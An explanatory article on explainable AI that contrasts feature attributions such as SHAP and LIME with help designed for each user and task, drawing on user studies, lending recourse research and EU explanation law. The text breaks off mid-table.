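# Model Explanations and Task-Specific Assistance: Who an Explanation Is For

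## What does an explanation of a model tell its reader?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. A payments company, for example, can fit a model to old transactions that investigators have labeled fraudulent or honest, and use it to give each new transaction a risk score. The score comes without reasons, and the fitted function usually has too many parameters for a person to read. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to address this with model explanations, which are computed from the model and its input and give information about why the model produced an output.

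Many of these explanations are shown to people who have a decision to make. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, show a fraud analyst's screen with the model's score, the details of the transaction, buttons to approve or decline it, and a panel that explains the score. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, gave analysts a panel of this kind, with a bar chart of how much each detail had contributed to the score and short phrases describing the chart.

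A journal editor choosing a reviewer for a submitted paper is in a similar position. Software compares the paper with each candidate's past publications and computes an affinity score, a measure of how closely the texts match. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, built a simplified version of this task, in which people match a short summary to one of three news articles. For some participants, they colored article words that raised the affinity score cyan and those that lowered it pink, with darker shades for larger effects. Dark cyan means only that a word raised the score a lot, though a reader may take it as a sign that the word matters to the choice.

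### Feature attributions and saliency maps

The analyst's bars and the editor's colors are both feature attributions. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as the amount of a payment, a word or a pixel. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. A saliency map shows these numbers as highlights on an image or text.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced such maps for deep image classifiers. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but close to any one image a linear formula approximates it. The weights of that formula are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, so a pixel gets a high number if a small change to it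 would change the score for, say, "dog" by a lot.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method for deriving a local linear formula from any model. LIME deletes random words from a text (or grays out patches of an image), records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

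*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then showed that LIME and five other methods all approximate a model's output as a base value plus a number for each feature. The paper sets three requirements for these numbers. Together with the base value, they should add up to the output exactly. A feature missing from the input should get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its number should not fall. Only one way of assigning the numbers meets all three requirements, and it was already known in game theory as the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, which is now a widely used family of methods.

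### How the Shapley value divides the credit

The Shapley value comes from the problem of dividing what a group produces together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the example of a landlord who does not work his field and landless peasants who can work it. Each participant's share is the amount they add to the harvest when they arrive, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could arrive. With one landlord and one peasant, each gets half the crop, since neither produces anything alone.

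In SHAP the participants are features and the harvest is the model's output. Write $F$ for the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference at the end is what feature $i$ adds to a group $S$ that does not yet contain it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

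Take a model with two features, A and B. Its output is 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 and B receives 20, which add up to the rise of 50 from 10 to 60. Adding A to an empty input would raise the output by 20, and removing A from the complete input would lower it by 40. A's 30 differs from both figures because A and B together raise the output by 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits that surplus equally between them. Even as a statement about the model, the 30 is only A's share of the credit under this rule, and a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of adding or removing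 A.

Calculating Shapley values for real models requires shortcuts, because $d$ features form $2^d$ groups, or more than a million for 20 features. It also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot run on an input with blanks, so SHAP methods typically fill the blanks with values from other data and average the model's outputs. Different rules for filling the blanks produce different versions of the Shapley value.

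### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An attribution is a claim about a model, and it can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the model, whether or not that influence was sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper argues that nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A better check is to delete the words with the highest attribution scores and see whether the output changes. The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

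An explanation can be faithful to a model and still look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, as one would expect if the explanation was correct.

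A reader may not notice when an explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change markedly. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but those from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation did not, even when no learned weights were left. The Guided Backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

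In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions can be used to tell a clue from a distraction. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. For some networks, a translucent watermark lay over 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue. For others, it lay over half of each, which made it noise. The networks trained with the clue relied on it. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) on photographs where the watermark carried no information. The networks trained with the noise showed no such drop.

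Yet all five attribution methods in the study, including a version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in both cases, and also in networks trained without watermarks. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in a test photograph accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training accounted for at most 3%. The finding concerns image networks and does not carry over directly to the analyst's bar chart, where features have no edges or brightness. But it does weaken a well-known success story from 2019, in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark that a horse classifier had learned to use, because a method that highlights every watermark will also highlight those a classifier relies on.

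An explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

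An entirely faithful attribution shows a fraud analyst what moved the model's score. But the analyst usually wants to know whether the transaction is fraudulent, and that depends on facts about the card, the buyer and the purchase. A good model's score is evidence of fraud, but an account of how the score came about is not further evidence unless the analyst can do something with it.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that the two questions can have different answers even when the model is the best one possible. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that blood pressure also rises with age. A reading that is unusually high for a young patient may be normal for an old one, so the best model uses age to correct the reading. SHAP, LIME and a range of other popular methods can then give age a nonzero number, which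 is reasonable as a description of the model's formula. But a doctor who took the number as a fact about the disease would wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. Statisticians call a feature like age here a suppressor variable. To interpret its number correctly, the doctor would need to know how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in the data, which cannot be learned from the model's function alone.

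An explanation can also simply fail to highlight the information a user needs. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the summary and all three candidate articles described an eruption of Chile's Calbuco volcano. Only a rise in river levels set the right article apart, and the SHAP highlights did not visibly mark it. The highlights could still have been faithful to the model, because words that appear in all three articles can raise each one's score without helping the reader choose among them.

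### The argument for designing around the user

These cases lead to a short argument about tools that are meant to help people decide:

1. A model explanation, if faithful, reports what was important to the model's output.
2. To perform a task well, a user may need other information.
3. So a tool meant to assist must be designed for the user and the task, and an explanation of the model cannot be assumed to serve.

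Kim and colleagues stated this explicitly. Their participants did worse with SHAP highlights and better with highlights made for the task. They concluded that a model explanation covers what is important in the model, "not necessarily what human users find important", and called on developers to specify each tool's intended use and users. In the same year, Chen and Talwalkar, who also worked on that study, argued more broadly for methods tailored to each use instead of general-purpose explanations. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had earlier made the narrower claim that Shapley values are not a natural fit for the human goals of explanation.

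The first premise is nearly a definition, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which is qualified by "may". How far the information a user needs differs from what an explanation supplies will vary from task to task, and finding out takes evidence from users. A designer could accept the argument, study a task, and still conclude that a model explanation is the right help. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a possible case, in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then judge whether these are good reasons to accept the prediction. Whether this helps depends on whether wrong predictions tend to come with reasons that the doctor can recognize as bad. If the reasons look just as good when the prediction is wrong, the list may persuade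 the doctor without helping.

Explanations may still be true, and they can help people whose question is about the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no control group that looked at the same photographs again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look alone. Still, the students had to decide whether to trust the model, and for that they needed to know what moved its score.

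## Who asks for explanations, and what does each person need?

The students judging the husky classifier had a question about the model. Someone who was denied a loan has a different question, which an explanation of what influenced the model's output may not answer. Philosophers disagree over whether an explanation can be good in itself or only as an answer to somebody's question, and designers face a version of this dispute.

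### Explanations as answers to questions

In the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation does not depend on who asks for it. On this view, to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements that include at least one law of nature. An astronomer can explain the position of Mars, for example, by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their earlier positions and velocities.

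The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how critics found deductions that meet these conditions but explain nothing. For example, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and these facts also explain the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall.

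Bas van Fraassen's 1980 book *The Scientific Image* treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The wording of the question doesn't settle which contrast is meant or what kind of information is relevant. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor is warped and not the one next to it, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The questioner may want to know what bent the conductor, or what purpose the bent shape has in a power station. Van Fraassen thought the length of a shadow could even explain the height of a flagpole or tower, if someone built it to cast a shadow of that length.

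Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the builder's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. They also complained that van Fraassen had put no limits on relevance. If an astrologer's idea of relevance counts, the positions of the planets could "explain" when a person died. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules astrology out, but then it is mostly science that separates good explanations from bad ones.

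A designer doesn't need to settle this, since even Hempel agreed that what enlightens a listener depends on the listener. But the objection is a reminder that an answer can fit the user's question perfectly and still be wrong.

Feature attributions fix in advance what the output is compared with and what counts as relevant. A SHAP chart compares the model's output for a case with a base value and shows each feature's share of the difference. Few people outside machine learning would think to ask for that. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, illustrates this with a developer and a regulator who both read the same attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it has explained anything. Researchers usually judge such plots by properties like faithfulness and stability, which describe how the plot relates to the model, not whether it answers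 the reader's question.

The paper proposes a different remedy from Kim and colleagues. It argues against a separate explanation for each audience and for a shared, "hospitable" record of each decision, which would give a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions and show where the answers differ. This would make it harder for a company to tell the regulator one thing and the customer another. But somebody would still have to work out which questions to include and whether people could act on the answers.

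### Four users and what each can do

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson noted that a doctor may put a road death down to bleeding, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. All four can be right. Each takes for granted what the others would change, and picks out the factor that their own profession deals with. The people around a machine-learning model differ in a similar way:

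| User | What the user can do | What the user may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or auditor | Correct the data, retrain the model, advise against using it | What does the model rely on, and where does it fail? |
| Professional who decides with the model's help | Follow the output, overrule it, look for more evidence | Is the output right in this case, and what should I do next? |
| Decision subject | Correct an error, contest the decision, change something and reapply | Why did they refuse me, and what would change their answer? |
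| Regulator | Demand information, order changes, impose fines | Does this system comply with the law? |

*GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explanation methods, similarly distinguishes between developers, domain experts and affected people. It adds that a transparent model or a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily meet the recipient's need.

Of the four, the developer asks the question that an attribution comes closest to answering, but only tests with developers can show whether attributions help them. A professional, such as a doctor or fraud analyst, mostly asks about the case and may learn more from another test or a phone call.

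Regulators need evidence of whether a company has met a legal requirement, and some can now demand it. Under the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, the EU's AI Office may order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them (Council of the European Union, 2026). During an inspection, its officials may also question staff and copy records. A feature attribution for a single decision would be a small part of this evidence. One policymaker quoted in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) found the technical definition of explainability "unsettling" because it was all about exposing a model's internals, with no clear objective.

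A job title is only a rough guide to what someone needs from an explanation. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) argues for describing people's knowledge separately from their needs. For instance, a data scientist whose loan application is rejected has a developer's knowledge and an applicant's needs. They could easily follow a SHAP chart and still not learn how to get the loan.

### What users asked for

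In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) studied what users need from explanations by interviewing 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. The researchers had listed nine types of question that existing explanation methods could answer, such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different output). They put these on cards and asked the practitioners which ones users raised.

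The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fit the nine types. The other 46 included 22 that were too specific to one product to generalize. The designers had the list of types in front of them for much of the interview, which may have steered their answers. The evidence is also second-hand, since it consists of what designers at one company said about their users.

One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users want to know why a delivery might be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a quick call might resolve a smaller problem. They need the real cause of the delay, which may differ from the factors that led the model to predict it.

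Another designer, who worked on a tool for doctors, said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". They already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that choice. The tool therefore looked for evidence the way a doctor would, finding papers that matched the patient and showing the statements for or against a treatment.

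For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked directly with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who screen reports of suspected child abuse and decide which to investigate. The county was introducing a model that used 461 features to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and expressed the prediction as a score from 1 to 20. The researchers watched the screeners at work, then had three teams review seven to nine past cases each with the score shown, and interviewed them afterwards.

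The screeners wanted to know why the model gave the scores it did and how much each factor mattered. One team also said it did not understand the score well enough to use it properly. That team needs a clear definition of the score and some figures on past outcomes, which a list of contributing factors does not provide.

The screeners also wanted to know what could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk, but the model could not provide that. It had learned which facts tend to go together with removal from home, not what causes it. For example, if a child with many past referrals gets a high score, deleting the referrals from the record would lower the score but leave the child in the same danger.

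The researchers built a "sandbox" in which users could change a child's details and see the new score. It was for what-if questions about the model, but the screeners had asked about the child. The screeners noticed this problem and worried that people would take the sandbox as advice. They thought it might be more useful to supervisors reviewing decisions afterwards.

In a trial of the finished tool, 13 screeners completed 73 case reviews. They marked a list of factor contributions, calculated with SHAP, as helpful in 91.8% of the reviews and the sandbox as helpful in 16.4%. This is evidence that professionals can want and like a model explanation. The trial does not show whether the explanations improved their decisions, because it relied on participants' own judgments of helpfulness and the case data behind the scores were synthetic. Twelve data and social scientists with no experience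 of child protection found the list helpful almost as often, at 90.7%, and one of them reported deferring completely to the model on a case that made no sense to them.

The two studies also differ on the value of showing similar past cases. An IBM designer said that natural resource analysts found similar examples very useful because they already reasoned by analogy. The child-welfare screeners thought that seeing similar families could bias them or become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Such a display went against their profession's rules of good practice, and the researchers left it out of the trial.

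Both studies predate the wide use of chatbots, and people may now ask other things of AI systems. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to propose that designers ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. This procedure puts the user before the method and can help designers find out what people need, but it is not new evidence about those needs.

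### What a refused loan applicant can do

Lending is a good test of these ideas because lenders already send explanations to people who have never seen the model. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders usually score the features with a method such as SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones in a letter. The official recommendation is to list up to four.

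The applicant might use the letter to spot discrimination, to correct a mistake in the records, or to find a way to get approved in future, which researchers call recourse. Cheon and colleagues examined the last of these. Their simplest example has 160 past borrowers and a model that makes the best possible prediction for each group:

| Borrowers | Did not repay | Repaid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
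| Under 60, savings below 60,000 | 40 | 10 | Refuse |
| Under 60, savings of 60,000 or more | 10 | 30 | Approve |
| 60 or over, savings below 60,000 | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| 60 or over, savings of 60,000 or more | 30 | 10 | Refuse |

Suppose a 65-year-old with low savings applies for a loan. The Shapley calculation starts from the average decision, which is 0.25 because the model approves 40 of the 160 applicants. Age or low savings alone is enough to reduce this to zero, so whichever comes first in the order is assigned the whole drop and the other is assigned nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets −0.125. A letter based on these numbers would be faithful to the model in giving age and savings as equally important reasons, but it would not help the applicant get a loan. The applicant cannot become younger, and saving more would not help because the model refuses everyone aged 60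 or over.

Cheon and colleagues propose to score each feature by its responsiveness, which is the probability that a random feasible change to that feature would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ is the model, and $A_j(x)$ is the set of changes the applicant could make to feature $j$, together with any side effects. For example, building a longer account history also makes the applicant older. Someone has to write down the limits on these changes, such as that age cannot be changed at will or that the number of loans must be a whole number. The computer then lists or samples the possible changes and runs the model on each.

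Another example in the paper is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Age scores 0.

A score of zero is reliable if the listed limits are correct, because further restrictions will not create new options. A high score is weaker evidence because it counts every possible change equally, though people find some changes much harder than others. The paper describes a variant that accounts for these differences in difficulty.

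Cheon and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets about borrowers, with three types of model. The table gives results for logistic regression, a simple and common type, as percentages of the applicants whom the model refused:

| Dataset | Could get approved by changing one feature | SHAP listed at least one such feature | SHAP did so when limited to changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
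| Home equity credit (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

In the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations contained no feature that the applicant could change to get approved. Part of this was unavoidable, because no single change would have helped 59% of the refused applicants, including 22.2% who could not get approved whatever they changed. But SHAP also failed to list a helpful feature for nearly half of the applicants who had one, and for all such applicants in the German data. A lender might try to fix the problem by leaving out features that nobody can change. This helped in all three datasets, but many applicants still got explanations without a helpful feature.

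Responsiveness scores are guaranteed to identify a helpful feature for everyone in the first column because the method lists only features with a score above zero. It lists nothing for everyone else. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from people with no possible route to approval, and alerting developers or regulators. That would protect these applicants from false hope, but it could also keep them from learning something useful, such as that the lender relied on a wrong date of birth.

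Even a responsive feature can be hard to act on if the applicant doesn't know which way to change it and by how much. Using more detailed data and a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have brought approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved by changing that feature only if it fell by at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations listed even one feature that would reliably bring approval once changed past some threshold in the direction people would expect.

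The income result is true of the model but would be bad advice for the applicant. It would be useful to the developer as a sign that the model has learned something absurd. Responsiveness scores are also model explanations, since they come from the model and its input, but they address a different question from SHAP values, one that Cheon and colleagues chose with the applicant in mind. No applicants took part in the study, so we don't know how many would manage to make the changes, or whether the lender would still be using the same model when they reapplied.

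### What EU law gives the applicant

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system a right to an explanation. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The wording does not require a lender, for example, to tell applicants what they could change.

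It is unclear how much practical effect this right has in December 2026. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, but the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most duties attached to those systems, until December 2, 2027 for areas such as employment and essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed areas. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on a plain reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until they do.

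An applicant may have a firmer claim to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had turned down an Austrian customer after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of how the procedure had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an explanation could suffice if it showed how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what responsiveness scores measure. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

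## What happened when model explanations were tested against help designed for the task?

Cheon and colleagues compared explanations by calculation alone. Kim and colleagues showed people either SHAP highlights or highlights designed for the task, and measured how many questions each group answered correctly.

### From choosing reviewers to matching news articles

The experiment started with a problem journal editors face in choosing reviewers. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published the study, an editor handling a new paper must choose three reviewers. The editor sees a list of candidates sorted by affinity score and can click on a name to see the person's website or publications. The scores shorten the search, but the editor can't tell from them whether a candidate has used the same methods or just works in the same broad field. In a 2022 survey that Kim and colleagues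 cite, 20% of people who had overseen reviewing at language-technology conferences found the scores of little or no use. Respondents cared more about concrete facts, such as whether a candidate had worked on similar tasks or datasets.

Experiments with real editors are slow and expensive, and it is often hard to say who the best reviewer would have been. The researchers therefore used a proxy task in which participants picked the news article that a summary came from. Anyone who reads the news could do this, and every question had one right answer.

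To build each question, the researchers took a summary and its article from a public collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. As wrong answers, they added the two other articles that the model scored as closest to the summary. Sometimes these covered the same event so fully that the summary fit all three articles, as happened with the Calbuco volcano. In those cases, the researchers added a fact to the summary that only the right article contained, such as the rise in river levels.

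They sorted the questions by hand. Easy questions had articles on different topics, and the right article always had the highest affinity score. Hard questions had articles on the same topic that differed only in small details, and the right article had the highest score 33.3% of the time, no better than guessing among three. Scores on hard questions can be very close. For a summary about the Yarmouk refugee camp in Syria, the articles scored 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72, although only the first mentioned the UN official's upcoming visit that opened the summary.

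### Four kinds of highlights

All participants saw the summary, the articles and the scores. The control group saw nothing more. The other four groups also saw highlights in the articles, and a different method produced the highlights for each group.

One group got the cyan and pink SHAP highlights. Kim and colleagues had compared SHAP with two other attribution methods and chose it because its numbers looked least like random ones and its highlights seemed the most meaningful. This suggests that they didn't deliberately pick a weak method, though their comparison didn't test faithfulness.

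Another group got highlights from BERTSum, a program that summarizes a text by picking out its key sentences. It marked three sentences per article in a single color. BERTSum takes only the article as input, so the highlights don't depend on the summary the participant is trying to match.

The last two groups got highlights that the researchers had designed for this task. A participant has to check whether each article contains every detail in the summary, so the method looks for the places where each detail might be:

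1. Split the article into sentences.
2. Take one sentence of the summary and score its similarity to every sentence in the article.
3. Highlight the three most similar article sentences in a color reserved for that summary sentence, with darker shades for higher scores.
4. Within those three sentences, give the darkest shade to any phrases that match the summary exactly.
5. Do the same for the other sentences of the summary, each with its own color, and for the other two articles.

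The two versions differ in how they measure similarity. The "Co-occurrence" version uses ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two sentences share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the sentences have $m$ and $n$ words and the longest such sequence has $L$, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

For example, the volcano summary begins "Chile's Calbuco Volcano already has erupted twice in 24 hours". One article has the sentence "Calbuco erupted twice in 24 hours, the geological agency said early Thursday". The sentences have 10 and 12 words and share six in the same order, so the score is 12/22, or about 0.55.

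The match for the river detail is much weaker. The summary mentions the rivers before the evacuation, while the article reverses the order. The longest shared sequence is only four words, from sentences of 17 and 21 words, which gives a score of about 0.21. The article sentence can still be selected, because the method takes the three best sentences however low they score.

The "Semantic" version is less sensitive to wording. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, such that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

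$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Both versions run a separate search for each sentence of the summary. The rise in river levels is a small part of a long article and may barely affect a score for the whole text, but here it had its own color and was easy to see. In the wrong articles, the method would also highlight three sentences for the river detail, but a participant could see that none of them mentioned a river. Neither version uses the affinity model or explains its score.

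### What the participants got right

Kim and colleagues recruited 275 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to the five groups. They excluded four who failed attention checks, leaving 271. Each participant did two practice questions and saw the correct answers, then answered 4 easy and 12 hard questions in random order, with up to three minutes per question. They had publicly registered the experiment and its main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

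| Group | Accuracy on hard questions | Average correct out of 12 | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (scores only) | 46.6% | 5.6 | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 35.2% | 4.2 | Less than control |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 4.4 | 48.9 |
| Co-occurrence | Higher than control | More than 5.6 | Less than control |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 7.0 | 32.9 |
| Always choosing the highest score | 33.3% | 4.0 | – |

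All four groups with highlights differed significantly from the control group in accuracy, after correction for four comparisons. Semantic highlights raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and saved about nine seconds per question. People with SHAP highlights also answered faster than the control group, but their accuracy was 11 points lower, little better than guessing. BERTSum highlights made people slower and less accurate.

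On easy questions, the groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, and all did slightly worse than the affinity score alone. The practical benefit of the Semantic highlights would therefore depend on how many cases are hard. If one case in four were hard and the results were otherwise the same, overall accuracy would rise by about three points instead of 12. Kim and colleagues suggest identifying the hard cases first and offering extra information only for those.

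The payments may also have affected the results. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, worth 50% of the base pay for that question if they answered within 30 seconds, 40% within a minute and less after that. Few people can read three news articles in the roughly 40 seconds they spent on average, so most must have skimmed. This probably made the highlights more influential than they would be for a careful reader with plenty of time. Editors are often in a hurry too, but they don't get a bonus for speed.

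### Liking the highlights and benefiting from them

Afterwards, the researchers asked the four groups that saw highlights whether the highlights had helped. Most people in each of these groups said they had, including in the two groups that had done worse than the control group.

This mistake is understandable, because each participant saw only one kind of highlight and could not know how well they would have done without it. Those who saw SHAP highlights also answered the questions faster than the control group, which may have felt like progress.

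Other answers were more informative. When asked what had helped most, majorities in the other three groups named the highlights, while the SHAP group was divided. The SHAP group also agreed most strongly that there were too many highlights. A designer who asked only whether the highlights were helpful would have missed these signs of trouble. But the other questions would not have revealed the problem with BERTSum, whose users mostly named the highlights as most helpful and still did badly.

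Chen and Talwalkar, two of the researchers, later wrote that explanations had made participants more confident while making their decisions worse. Their evidence for the added confidence is that most participants found the highlights helpful, but finding highlights helpful is different from being more confident in one's answers. The experiment does show that people can sincerely recommend a tool that is harming their performance.

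Some researchers still judge explanations by ratings alone. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tried to improve explanations of why a system marks a product review as fake. They interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews and turned the answers into instructions for a language model that writes explanations. Then 166 participants compared these explanations with word highlights on a scale from −2 to +2, where a positive score meant a preference for the written explanations. The average was 1.20 for help with decisions and 1.33 for satisfaction.

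The study did not measure whether either kind of explanation helped anyone spot a fake review. Ratings for decision support and trust were almost perfectly correlated (0.96), so participants may not have judged usefulness separately from their general impression.

Naveed and colleagues designed their explanations around how users think rather than what the task requires. One of their interviewees had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then learned that this was often wrong. An explanation that matches such a belief may be popular because it repeats the user's mistake. The highlights in the document-matching experiment were based on what someone has to find to answer correctly, and the researchers then checked the answers.

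### Did SHAP fail because the model was guessing?

The affinity score was useless on the hard questions. A faithful explanation of a useless score can only show what produced it, so it would be surprising if SHAP had helped. Kim and colleagues similarly say that, where the model is wrong, the explanation becomes something like a justification of the error.

The way the researchers built the questions made such failures likely. As wrong answers, they chose articles with high affinity scores, and they called a question hard if its articles were difficult to tell apart. The easy questions were no better a test of SHAP, because the score was always right and people could just follow it. The experiment had no questions on which the model was usually right but sometimes wrong, which is when an explanation is supposed to be most useful, by helping people notice the errors.

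But this doesn't fully explain the result. The control group saw the same useless scores and got 46.6% right, so people could work out some answers by reading. The SHAP highlights removed most of that advantage. They may have led participants to trust the scores more, or drawn attention to the wrong words and left people guessing. Either would produce an accuracy of about a third, so we can't tell from the averages which happened. It would help to know how often each group chose the article with the highest score.

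A later experiment, reported in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), used a better model for a similar task. Participants had degrees in law or administration and worked in legal roles. They read a confidentiality agreement and a statement about it, and decided whether the agreement supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the matter. They could reveal the answer of a model whose F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false alarms and misses, was about 90%.

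One group got the model's answer, its confidence and feedback after each decision. Another group got the same and also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model most. Here is how the two groups compared:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| How far people's F1 score fell below the model's | 10.7 points | 9.6 points |
| People correct when the model was correct | 84.2% | 87.0% |
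| People correct when the model was wrong | 26.9% | 14.8% |

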